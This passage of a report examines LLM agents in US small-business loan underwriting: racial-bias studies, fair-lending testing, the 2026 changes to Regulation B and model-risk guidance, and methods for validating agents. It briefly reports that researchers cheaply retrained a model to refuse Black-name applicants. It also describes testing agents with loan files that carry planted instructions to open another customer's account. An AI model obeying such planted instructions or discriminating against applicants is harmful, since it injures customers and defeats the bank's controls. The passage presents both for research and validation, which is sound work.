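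To find out whether that information could affect a decision, they added a multiple of it to the numbers for a single application:

new h = h + α × μ

Here h is the model's internal list of numbers at one layer, and α sets the strength of the push. The experiment pushed h towards the Black-name average for 32 white-name applications that Gemma had approved. At α = 40, in layers 18 to 24, nearly all the approvals became refusals. For refused applications, pushing h in either direction rarely produced an approval. In Qwen, by contrast, approvals of Black-name applications were the easiest to reverse. Llama's output became incoherent, so its results are inconclusive.

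#### What amplification does and does not show

In ordinary use, changing the name shifts the model's internal numbers by about 1 × μ, since μ is the average effect of that change. Across the 1,500 pairs, this shift had almost no effect on decisions. The experiment's pushes were 5 to 40 times as large. The natural shift is about 1% of the size of the whole internal representation, so the strongest push was about 40%. Gemma changes its decisions under such a push, but this does not mean that it discriminates between applicants in normal operation.

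The experiment shows that the information is connected to the decision and that something in the model normally keeps it from having an effect. Tripathy and Buckmann checked whether any difference between names would also reverse decisions, by calculating μ from pairs of names within one racial group. Those pushes reversed far fewer decisions, but the within-group differences were also much smaller, so multiplying them by the same α gave a weaker push. This may explain part of the result.

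The researchers next tested changes to the model's instructions, which a bank is more likely to make than changes to its internal numbers. They had another model rewrite Gemma's instructions repeatedly and kept the versions that widened the racial gap without mentioning race. Four separate searches each produced a winning version, which they tried on 500 new pairs. Two of the four told Gemma to consider the applicant's name. With one of these, Gemma approved 37.6% of white-name applications and 10.0% of Black-name ones, and with the other it approved 24.4% and 2.8%. The two versions that did not mention names had smaller gaps, 15.6% against 7.8% and 19.6% against 17.8%.

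All four told the model to favour applicants who fitted the lender's established idea of a dependable borrower. A credit manager could write a similar instruction without thinking about race. A matched test therefore shows only how the model behaves with the instructions it had during the test, and the bank should repeat the test when those instructions change.

The researchers also retrained 5,888 of Gemma's 12 billion parameters to make it refuse applicants with Black names. The training used 500 pairs of applications and cost less than a dollar. This shows that sabotage or careless retraining could make a model discriminate, but it is little evidence about models that nobody has trained to do so.

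Tripathy and Buckmann recommend that auditors examine a model's internals as well as its decisions. A bank can examine the internals of an open model it runs on its own computers, but it usually needs the vendor's help if it rents a model over the internet.

### Unequal scrutiny before the decision

Equal approval rates can also hide differences in how applicants are treated. If the agent asks one bakery for three more documents and approves an identical one at once, both may get their loans, but the first waits longer. If its owner gives up while looking for the documents, the application may be recorded as withdrawn rather than refused. Testing how models read bank statements can reveal this kind of inequality early. *MortarBench*, for example, found that models flagged deposits from people with non-English names as foreign.

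Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Gaps*, looked for unequal treatment by teams of agents. Their main study concerns hiring, but they also simulated 24,000 credit applications. The same LLM played a credit analyst, a risk officer and a borrower's advocate, who assessed each application before a further underwriting review. Within each set of matched applications, the researchers kept income, loan amount and payments the same and varied details such as ethnic identity, university or an employment gap. They recorded the agents' scores, votes and requests for further investigation during the process.

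The table gives the range across four combinations of model and loan type, using small models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

| Change to the application | Difference in approvals | Difference at intermediate steps |
|---|---|---|
| Minority instead of majority identity | Between −1.8 and +3.7 percentage points, with no consistent direction | Requests for investigation 0.01 to 3.18 points higher |
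| Less prestigious university | 0.4 to 1.6 points lower | Slightly lower scores |
| Gap in income after a layoff | 0.6 to 7.9 points lower | Requests for investigation 0.2 to 14.3 points higher |

Minority applicants faced more requests for investigation in all four combinations, although in one the difference was almost zero. The researchers report these as raw differences and claim no statistical significance. The agents requested investigations but did not carry them out, so the requests don't show what an applicant would have had to provide.

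The layoff result is the largest, but also the easiest for a lender to defend, because someone who recently lost a job may lose the next one too, even if their current income is the same. An officer might well want to ask about a recent layoff, but an applicant's ethnic identity gives no such reason for concern.

Morla and colleagues also recorded whether models asked for more information and found no significant difference between groups. Their lending test was far too small to rule out a difference of three percentage points, so the two results don't contradict each other. A bank could find out whether its own system asks some groups for more documents by logging every request and comparing matched files.

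### How lenders test for discrimination

US lenders were testing statistical models for discrimination long before they used LLMs. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about this testing. Everyone they interviewed at a lender covered by fair-lending law described a dedicated team for it. They interviewed nobody from smaller lenders, and they did the interviews before the recent changes in federal rules.

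A lender usually starts by rating how much a model could affect customers. Reviewers then check its inputs for protected characteristics and for variables that could stand in for them. Some lenders keep green, yellow and red lists of variables. For the riskiest models, such as those that approve or price loans, the team also compares outcomes between groups. A common measure is the adverse impact ratio, one group's approval rate divided by another's. For the lender with one cut-off in the earlier example, it is 44 ÷ 68, or 0.65. In employment, a ratio below 0.80 is a conventional warning sign, but interviewees said regulators had never given lenders a definite threshold.

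Most lenders don't know their applicants' race, except in mortgage lending, where applicants may disclose it. They estimate it from surnames and addresses, using a method described in a white paper by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the main credit-discrimination rule. Interviewees said they had no comparable method for characteristics such as disability.

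#### Searching for a less discriminatory model

If the gap is large, many lenders look for a less discriminatory model, one that predicts about as well but has a smaller gap. They usually remove one input at a time, retrain the model and compare the results. A few lenders build thousands of candidates and choose the fairest among those that lose no more than 1% to 2% in performance. At other lenders, the business side rejects any alternative that performs even slightly worse. One interviewee thought this inconsistent, because the same lenders let a model's performance fall by several per cent before they retrain it.

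Many lenders also keep the people who build models from seeing data on race, because they fear that using it would count as disparate treatment. A modeller may learn only that the model failed and has to change, not why. One lender gives its modellers an automated tool that estimates the gap, but limits how often they can run it so they can't infer the race data.

Several interviewees said that removing inputs one at a time already works badly for complex machine-learning models. It works even less well for an LLM agent, which reads whole documents and has no fixed list of inputs. A lender could instead compare versions of the agent that have different instructions or see different parts of the file. For example, it could hide names and schools from the agent that writes the recommendation and check whether the gap between groups of applicants narrows without increasing defaults.

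Interviewees said examinations by regulators motivated this work far more than lawsuits did. However, business executives made the final choice, and they could reject the fair-lending team's advice and accept the legal risk. Some teams spent much of their effort documenting why a gap was justified instead of reducing it. Black and colleagues conclude that supervision made these programmes routine but also left them vulnerable to a change in political priorities.

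### US rules since July 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, passed in 1974, bans discrimination in any part of a credit transaction, including business loans. Regulation B, which implements the Act, for decades recognised an "effects test", under which a neutral practice could be discriminatory because of its results. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April and effective from 21 July, amended the provisions on disparate impact. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the rule expressly eliminates the effects test.

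The Act prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" characteristics such as race. The CFPB concluded that this phrase does not refer to an action's effects, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reports that the agency will no longer use disparate impact to enforce the Act.

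The rule does not settle what the Act means. Black and colleagues point out that courts have consistently read the Act as covering disparate impact. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will accept the new reading. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*, an article for consumers' lawyers, describes a lawsuit in the federal court for the District of Columbia that seeks to vacate the rule.

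Lenders can still be liable for disparate impact under other laws. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) lists the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, and advises lenders to keep analyzing outcomes. The Fair Housing Act covers home loans but not the bakery owner's loan for ovens, so the owner's protection against a neutral rule with unequal effects now depends largely on state law.

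Disparate treatment remains illegal under Regulation B. If an agent charges an applicant more because their name suggests their race, the end of the effects test is no defence for the lender. The lender also can't deliberately use a variable such as a postcode as a substitute for race. The end of the test therefore matters most for rules that are neutral in both wording and purpose, like the single cut-off that approved 68 applicants in one group and 44 in the other.

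### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company, over its automated underwriting and other practices. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had not adequately tested its models for discriminatory results.

One of the disputed inputs was the cohort default rate, which measures how often a school's former students default on their loans. Because the rate is the same for everyone who attended a school, two graduates of different schools with equal incomes, debts and credit histories could get different results based on how other people had repaid. The attorney general alleged that using the rate disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants in approvals and loan terms. A lender that defended the rate as a predictor of default would still have to show that the applicant's own finances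 could not predict default about as well.

The allegations also covered a rule that automatically refused applicants who did not have at least a green card, the US permit for permanent residence. Such a rule requires no machine learning, and testing only the statistical model would miss it because the refusal happens before the model scores anyone. A bank that adds an agent to an older rules engine has the same problem and needs to test the combined system, including the points where staff can override it and may introduce their own bias.

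The settlement required Earnest to set up fair-lending tests and internal controls for its models and to report to the attorney general. Because the company settled, no court decided whether its use of the models had broken the law.

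## What counts as a model under model-risk guidance

US banks test their credit models for discrimination. Bank supervisors also advise them to validate each model, record its purpose and have independent experts question it, which banks call model risk management. This advice covers the agent that underwrites the bakery's loan only if the agent counts as a model, and the supervisors changed the definition of a model in April 2026.

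The new guidance, known as SR 26-2, is the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which also supervises banks.

### What changed from the 2011 guidance

SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011 and the FDIC adopted in 2017. CBA (2025), a trade association for US consumer banks, called SR 11-7 an effective foundation for managing model risk, even with AI, but wanted it clarified because it had gone nearly 15 years without a meaningful update.

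Under SR 11-7, a model was any quantitative method that used statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. SR 26-2 narrows the definition to "complex" methods and drops mathematical theories from the list. It also explicitly excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet sum, and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind its design or use. The agencies do not define "complex", so a bank has to decide whether a ten-line scorecard qualifies.

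The agencies also narrowed the definition of model risk. In 2011 it was the potential for adverse consequences, including damage to the bank's reputation. It is now the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. If a faulty model leads the bank to refuse the bakery a loan it could have repaid, the bank loses the interest it would have earned. The bakery owner's loss is not model risk unless it also costs the bank money, for example through a lawsuit.

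The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but a smaller bank may also find it relevant if it uses many complex models or does business that community banks traditionally don't. The OCC's covering bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), describes the guidance as applicable to all community banks, subject to those limits. A $5 billion bank can probably rely on its usual controls if it makes ordinary loans using a purchased credit score, but it has less reason to do so if it lends nationwide using its own models.

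The bulletin also withdrew the OCC's handbook booklet on model risk, a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering, and the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring. Credit scores are still subject to model risk management because they fit the new definition, but examiners now have only general principles to apply to them.

### What a bank risks by ignoring the guidance

SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and examiners will not issue a supervisory criticism (a formal finding that a bank has a weakness to fix) just because a bank does not comply with it. The guidance cites 2021 rules in which each agency had already promised not to criticise banks merely for departing from guidance.

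Under the same footnote, the agencies may still act against violations of law, or "unsafe or unsound practices", that result from poor management of model risk. Suppose a bank never validated its scorecard and used it to approve 2,000 businesses that could not repay. Examiners could object to the unsafe lending, and the missing validation would help them show why it happened, but they could not object simply because the bank had departed from SR 26-2. If the scorecard had led the bank to charge applicants more because of their race, the ban on discrimination would apply regardless of the guidance.

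The more readily examiners use this threat, the more it worries banks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October 2026 the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked the agencies to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism. She was concerned that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

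### How much attention a model deserves

SR 26-2 breaks model risk into several parts so that a bank can decide how closely to examine each model.

- **Inherent risk** comes from the model itself. It rises with the model's complexity and the number or importance of its assumptions, and also depends on the quality of its inputs and the limits of its data.
- **Exposure** is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions. A bank can measure it, for instance by the size of the loan portfolio that the model affects.
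- **Purpose** is what the bank uses the model for. Models that help meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk generally count as riskier than others.
- **Materiality** combines exposure and purpose.

Suppose the bakery's bank uses one scorecard to help decide $400 million of small-business loans and to choose which existing customers to invite to a seminar. The scorecard's assumptions and data are the same in both uses, so its inherent risk is about the same. But its materiality is high in lending and close to zero for the seminar. For an immaterial use, the bank may need only to keep the model on record, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material, such as marketing starting to use the score to decide who receives loan offers.

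An accurate model can still carry high model risk if the bank misuses it, for example by applying a scorecard built from restaurant loans to farms. Banks should also consider the combined risk of their models. If the credit score and the model that sets reserves against bad loans both rely on the same misread tax return, both will be wrong, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

### The footnote on generative and agentic AI

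In a footnote to the definition, the agencies call generative and agentic AI models "novel and rapidly evolving" and exclude them from the scope of the guidance. They add that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine suitable controls for any tool, process or system the guidance does not cover. The principles still apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic.

A bank therefore still needs controls on an underwriting agent, but because of the exclusion it cannot look to SR 26-2 for what those controls should be. A reader of the OCC's bulletin could easily miss this, because the bulletin repeats the exclusion twice and omits the sentence that follows it.

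A bank that buys its agent also has to manage the vendor. SR 26-2 advises banks to validate purchased models even if the vendor keeps the code secret, but the exclusion applies to purchased agents too. The agencies' separate guidance on suppliers still covers those agents. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* reports that the agencies proposed a replacement for that guidance in September 2026, which would match the scrutiny of each supplier to its risk. Like SR 26-2, the replacement would set no enforceable standards.

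### Five kinds of software in the bakery's application

The table applies the definition and the footnote to software that the bank might use on the bakery's application.

| Software | Does SR 26-2 cover it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score that estimates the chance of default | Yes | It uses statistical theory to turn data into an estimate |
| Rule that refers any coverage ratio below 1.25 to an officer | Probably not | It applies a fixed condition and estimates nothing |
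| LLM that only extracts figures | No | It is generative AI |
| LLM that drafts the credit memo | No | It is generative AI, and its main output is text |
| Agent that calls the credit score and recommends refusal | The score, but not the agent | The exclusion covers the agent and not the model it calls |

If the bank's analysts chose the fixed rule's 1.25 coverage threshold after a statistical study of past defaults, then statistical theory underpins the rule's design, and the exclusion for rule-based software no longer clearly applies. The rule would still have to meet the main definition to count as a model, and its output, "refer to an officer", is not a quantitative estimate. The study, which estimated how defaults vary with coverage, looks much more like a model than the rule does.

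Whether SR 26-2 covers data extraction can depend on the technology used. Some older OCR software recognises characters with a neural network that is not generative. The guidance might cover that software, although a bank could argue that a recognised character is not a quantitative estimate. A vision-language model that reads a tax return is generative, even if it returns only the number 54,000. Switching from the OCR software to such a model might therefore take the task out of the guidance while adding the risk of invented values.

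A drafted memo can also contain estimates, such as a statement that the bakery's sales should grow by 5% next year. If the LLM made up that figure, SR 26-2 does not cover the forecast because it is the work of generative AI. If the LLM took the figure from the bank's statistical forecasting model, the guidance covers that model. The memo could be identical in both cases, so the bank needs to know where the figure came from.

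An agent that calls a credit-scoring model is the hardest case. Input quality is part of a model's inherent risk, so anyone who validates the score has good reason to examine the figures the agent feeds into it. SR 26-2 also advises further analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original use. If the bank built the score to predict credit card repayment and the agent uses it to judge a bakery, the bank should check that the score works for that purpose. These checks would not show whether the agent weighs the score sensibly against the accountant's letter about the roadworks. The guidance leaves out that judgment, which may decide the bakery's application.

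### Is the exclusion a mistake?

One defence of the exclusion is that the technology changes too fast for fixed guidance. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, a June 2026 American Banker article, takes this view and stresses that banks still have to govern these systems. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, gave a related reason in a speech on 1 May (Federal Reserve, 2026). She said that supervisors had expanded the scope of the old guidance over time, and that the agencies now expect other risk-management and governance practices to support the use of generative and agentic AI.

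Model risk management developed around scorecards that stay the same until the bank changes them. When a bank rents an LLM, the vendor may have updated it since the last validation. Guidance written in 2026 for that year's agents could soon look as dated as the guidance it replaced.

Critics answer that banks are left to work out the hardest part alone, as American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues. The article cites a finding that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, but few people used the technology at the start of that period, and the figure is weak evidence about lending. The better argument is that rapid change is a reason to check a system more often, and the exclusion leaves banks without a common standard for doing so. Two banks could use the same agent to review a loan application from the same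 bakery, one after months of testing and the other after a vendor's demonstration, and both would be consistent with SR 26-2.

Controls could instead depend on what a system has authority to do, whatever technology it uses. The OCC moved in this direction on 4 November 2026, when it announced a framework for its examiners in the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). (Federal agencies adopted "super intelligence" as their term for AI after an executive order that autumn.) In the framework, the OCC suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, how far the bank has transferred decisions to it, and the degree of human oversight. SR 26-2 covers neither a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions nor a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents, but by the OCC's standard the agent may be riskier.

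The framework includes four example tiers of risk. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC puts "real-time credit decisioning" in the top tier and "SI-assisted underwriting" in the one below. An agent that recommends refusing the bakery's loan would presumably belong in the second tier, and would move to the top one if the bank let it refuse the loan on its own. Han's four levels of authority follow the same logic.

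The tier depends on the bank keeping the agent within its permitted use. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the OCC suggests describing that use in terms a bank can test, and treating activity outside it as a possible control failure even if the result looks reasonable. If a bank approved an agent to summarise loan files and officers began asking it which applicants to refuse, the bank would have a problem to fix even if every answer were sensible.

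A system's authority is a better guide than its technology to how much control it needs, but the bank should choose tests that suit the technology, because an LLM that can give different answers to the same file needs different tests from a scorecard that can't. The OCC's framework, issued seven months after the OCC and other agencies excluded agents from model-risk guidance, allows for both considerations. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that, in the OCC's view, some model-risk principles "may be instructive" for these systems, with validation adapted to how often they change and how much their output varies.

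The framework, which Mayer Brown calls the first AI-specific one from any federal bank regulator, fills only part of the gap. It is for examiners of banks supervised by the OCC, not the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, and it creates no new requirements. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, although the law firm advises them to pay attention to it.

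Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the group representing state bank supervisors, who oversee about 79% of US banks, has published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers that state examiners may use. Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some usable tools.

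### The planned request for information

When the agencies issued SR 26-2, they promised to publish a request for information "in the near future", which would ask banks and the public for views before the agencies decide whether to act. According to the OCC's bulletin, the request would address model risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. On 12 June 2026, CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described the request as planned. Searches up to 3 December 2026 found no published request, so only its announced subject is known.

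Two other documents are easy to mistake for it. In March 2021 the agencies asked banks about AI and machine learning, including whether they needed clearer rules, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Seek Information on Banks’ Use of AI, Machine Learning* (2021). In late 2026 the FDIC published its own request, which mentions agentic AI but concerns examinations of banks' computer systems, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

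Examiners are already asking banks about AI, without waiting for the joint request. CNA, citing unnamed sources, reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve have begun using routine examinations to ask banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending. By October, all three agencies were also asking what limits banks place on agents, who approves the agents' actions, whether the bank can audit their decisions and how it would shut them down. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) attributes this to two people familiar with the matter and ties the questions mainly to cybersecurity. A bank with an underwriting agent should still expect these questions.

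### Rules in other countries and in the US mortgage market

Unlike the US agencies, other supervisors have not excluded generative AI. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's statement SS1/23 took effect on 17 May 2024 for banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Its definition of a model allows qualitative as well as quantitative output, so a system that drafts credit memos is not excluded merely because it produces text. The regulator also asks banks to consider similar controls for complex decision rules that are not models but materially affect the business. The bakery's 1.25 rule is too simple to qualify, but a rules engine with hundreds of interacting conditions might.

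Guideline E-23, from Canada's federal financial supervisor, goes further by including AI and machine-learning methods in its definition of a model. It applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, with no size threshold like the American $30 billion, and takes effect on 1 May 2027. In November 2025 Singapore's central bank proposed separate guidelines for AI risk management instead of broadening the definition of a model. They would apply to all financial institutions and cover generative AI and agents, with a 12-month transition period once they are final.

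US mortgage lenders also face conditions from the companies that buy their loans. Since 3 March 2026, Freddie Mac has required the lenders it deals with to govern their use of AI and machine learning. Fannie Mae requires lenders to confirm the data they enter into Desktop Underwriter, including data extracted by an agent. These terms are contractual, and a lender that breaks them may have to buy the loan back. A mortgage lender may therefore have more to lose by breaking a buyer's rules on AI than by ignoring SR 26-2. Neither company's rules would apply to the bakery's loan for ovens.

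## How an underwriting agent can be validated

SR 26-2 excludes underwriting agents, but a bank can apply its model validation method to them by analogy. The Federal Reserve and the other two agencies that issued the guidance describe validation as checking whether a model performs as expected and where its limits lie. Validation consists of an assessment of conceptual soundness, along with outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. The agencies also give advice on effective challenge and vendor products.

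*Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that an agent's behaviour depends on the documents it searches, the tools it calls, the orchestration and the random sampling inside the LLM. Testing only the LLM would therefore miss much of the system. The bakery's bank should first define what it is validating as one recorded combination of LLM version, instructions, tools, policy documents and orchestration. Changing any of these produces a different system, even if the product's name stays the same.

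### Conceptual soundness

To check a scorecard's conceptual soundness, a validator examines why its designers chose their data, assumptions and method, and how they tested it. If the validator asks why a late payment lowers an applicant's score by 40 points, the designers can answer from the records of past loans. Nobody can explain an LLM's billions of parameters this way. SR 26-2 says that theory may be less practical than other evidence for some models, and suggests interpretability measures or comparison with other models.

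The validator can start by asking why the agent's designers chose an LLM for each task it performs. An LLM is well suited to reading an accountant's letter, but ordinary code can reliably divide $54,000 by $45,000 to get a debt service coverage ratio. An agent that works out this ratio in its own text has a design fault, even if every ratio in the test is right.

Interpretability measures can show whether an input moves the result in a sensible direction. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) applied one such measure to three small LLMs that estimated whether borrowers would repay. According to Gemma 2 9B's explanation, more debt relative to income makes repayment less likely. But at high levels of debt, this input pushed the model's estimates towards repayment. A validator who relied on the model's explanation would have missed this.

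#### LLMs against conventional credit models

Comparing the agent with other models matters most if it estimates the chance of default itself, because banks already have good tools for that. The table gives results from two studies, again measured by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Data | Method | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card clients | AdaBoost | 0.793 |
| Credit card clients | Random forest | 0.790 |
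| Credit card clients | Claude Sonnet 5, given the forest's output | 0.782 |
| Credit card clients | Logistic regression | 0.733 |
| Credit card clients | Claude Sonnet 5 alone | 0.719 |
| Lending Club loans | LightGBM | 0.73 |
| Lending Club loans | LightGBM and Gemma 2 9B combined | 0.70 |
| Lending Club loans | Gemma 2 9B | 0.67 |
| Lending Club loans | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 |
| Lending Club loans | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.61 |

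AdaBoost, random forests and LightGBM combine many small decision trees. Datta and Prahallad (2026), in *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, trained their conventional models on 24,000 credit card clients, gave Claude 12 labelled examples, and tested all of the models on the same 2,000 other clients. AlMarri and colleagues used 396,000 loans from Lending Club, a US online lender. They trained LightGBM on 80% of the loans and gave the LLMs no examples.

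Both comparisons give the conventional models far more data, which makes the test of the methods unfair. But the comparisons still reflect the choice facing a bank with years of loan records.

Claude caught 47% of defaulters and the random forest caught 37%, which Datta and Prahallad see as one advantage for Claude. But Claude also flagged more clients, about 20% compared with the forest's 12%. If a bank lowered the forest's cut-off until it flagged as many clients as Claude, the forest would probably catch as many defaulters, because it ranks clients better. Adding the forest's output to the prompt brought Claude almost up to the forest's level, while adding Claude's output to a forest made no difference.

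These results cover one recent LLM with its extended reasoning switched off and three small ones from 2024. Neither test included text such as the letter about the roadworks, although LLMs have more to offer when there is text to read. Golec and AlabdulJalil (2025), in *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk*, a review of 60 studies, note that important information about a borrower is often in free text, such as news and analysts' reports.

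Tabular foundation models, the newest alternative to conventional credit models, aren't LLMs either. They are pretrained on large numbers of tables, many of them synthetic. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 sets of default data, and these models did best on average. Their gains were largest where there were few loans or few defaults, as at many small-business lenders. So for structured figures, the evidence favours an agent that calls a separate credit model over one that estimates default itself.

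### Testing from single fields to live applications

If the validator tests the smallest parts of the agent first, an error is easier to trace to its cause.

The validator needs an answer key for each extracted field. To make it, two people read every test document without seeing the agent's output and then settle their differences. The key has to record what each deposit is as well as its amount, because Toles and colleagues found with *MortarBench* that models misjudge transactions even when the text is already correct. Omitted and invented values both count as errors. The validator should report the fields that enter the coverage ratio separately from fields like the phone number, or high accuracy on easy fields will hide mistakes in the important ones.

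The validator checks the log of each tool call to see whether the agent sent 54,000 and 45,000 to the calculator, opened the right customer's file and consulted the current credit policy. The test should also include broken tools. If the credit bureau's system returns an error, the validator checks whether the agent stops and reports it or invents a plausible score.

Validators have to test an agent's permissions by attacking them, for instance with a loan file that contains an instruction to open another customer's account. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) argues that watching agents behave obediently cannot establish that the limits on them work.

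Next, the validator runs complete files through the system and examines the recommendations. A recommendation can look right because errors cancel out. If the agent counts the bakery's $6,000 transfer as sales but misses a real sale of $6,000, the ratio is still 1.20. The system can also fail even if each agent works well when tested alone, since one agent may not pass on the roadworks letter that the next agent needs. The validator should run each file several times and compare the results with the judgment of officers who worked from the original documents.

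The last test is to run the agent alongside human officers, which software engineers call shadow mode. The agent processes live applications while officers decide them as usual, and only the validators see its output. The trial can expose problems that nobody put in the test set, such as a bank's newly redesigned statements. If officers saw the output, some of their agreement with the agent would come from following it.

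At every stage, the bank should score the agent's raw output before anyone edits it, and count a missing or unusable output as an error. It should also compare the agent with the software it already has, not only with manual work. If the rules engine already flags a ratio below 1.25, the agent adds nothing by repeating the flag. Ahmadi Achachlouei recommends all three practices for agents that help banks validate models, and they suit underwriting equally well.

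Ahmadi Achachlouei illustrates the point with five scripted stand-ins for agents, tested on six versions of an invented scorecard. Under ordinary scoring, four flawed stand-ins each got four of the six cases right, though one of them only repeated what automatic tests had already reported. When the scoring gave credit only for faults that those tests had missed, all four scored zero. No LLM took part, so the exercise is evidence about scoring methods but not about how good real agents are.

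### How many files a test needs

Suppose the agent makes no errors in n files. If its true error rate were p, and errors in different files were independent, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Independent files tested, with no errors | Upper limit on the error rate |
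|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A test of 300 files with no errors puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 1% (299 files are just enough). One error among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and the bank would then need a total of 473 files, with no further errors, to bring it back to 1%.

Good agents will often fail a test that allows no errors. If an agent's true error rate is 0.5%, half the rate the bank would accept, it has a 22% chance of processing 300 files without an error. A bank with enough files may prefer a larger sample that allows a few errors.

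The arithmetic is also valid only if the tests are independent. Three hundred versions of the bakery's file with different names and amounts are closer to one test than to 300, since a weakness that affects one version probably affects them all. For the same reason, 40 fields in each of 300 files do not amount to 12,000 independent tests. The files must also be new to the agent. If developers fix the errors they find and run the same 300 files again, a clean result is weak evidence, because they have fitted the system to those files.

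Before the test, the bank has to define what counts as an error. It could count any wrong field, or only mistakes that change the recommendation or leave out a fact the officer needed. The second definition gives a much lower error rate for the same agent.

#### Rare and costly cases

An agent can meet the 1% limit on a random sample and still have an expensive weakness. Suppose 0.5% of files contain repayments to a lender that the applicant didn't disclose, and the agent misses them every time. The resulting error rate is only 0.5%, and a random sample of 300 files has a 22% chance of containing no such case. If the bank handles 20,000 applications a year, the agent will miss undisclosed debts in 100 of them. At an average loss of $20,000 per file, the cost would be $2 million.

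The bank should therefore collect separate samples of rare but costly cases: undisclosed debts, forged statements, planted instructions, missing pages and accounts in several currencies. To put an upper limit of 1% on the error rate for undisclosed debts alone, it needs 300 independent files that contain them. Few banks have that many. A bank can insert undisclosed debts into genuine files, but 30 variations on each of ten originals are closer to ten independent tests than to 300.

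Someone also has to think of the test cases, and *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that an analyst generally can't list every dangerous scenario for an agent in advance. This seems right for a system that reads whatever applicants upload, and it is a reason to limit the agent's authority even after it has passed every test.

### Outcomes analysis

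Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what happened. The bank can check an extracted figure immediately against the page it came from. To check a recommendation to lend, it has to know whether the borrower repaid, and that evidence arrives slowly and is partly missing.

If the bank approves a five-year loan to the bakery in January 2027 and the bakery defaults in 2030, the vendor will probably have replaced the LLM several times by then. Missed payments in the first months give an earlier warning, although businesses that fail quickly may differ from those that fail later. Default rates are also imprecise when there are few borrowers. If 5% of 300 borrowers default, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points either way, so the bank couldn't confidently tell a 5% default rate from one of 7%.

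The bank can avoid waiting for loan outcomes by running the agent on old files whose outcomes are known. But the LLM may do better on these files than on new applications, because its training text describes what happened later. An agent that reads a restaurant's loan application from 2019 may draw on its knowledge of the pandemic. AlMarri and colleagues removed loan dates and addresses, partly to keep their LLMs from using such outside knowledge. Removing dates would be harder in a real loan file, where almost every page has one.

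#### Applicants the bank refused

Lenders train their scoring models only on accepted applicants, because nobody knows whether the refused ones would have repaid. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, 2019) explains that this biases the models. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) adds that the missing outcomes distort tests of a model as well as its training.

Suppose a bank runs an agent on 1,000 old applications. It had approved 700, of which 35 defaulted, and refused 300.

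| Agent's recommendation | Bank approved, borrower repaid | Bank approved, borrower defaulted | Bank refused, outcome unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 650 | 20 | 60 |
| Refuse | 15 | 15 | 240 |

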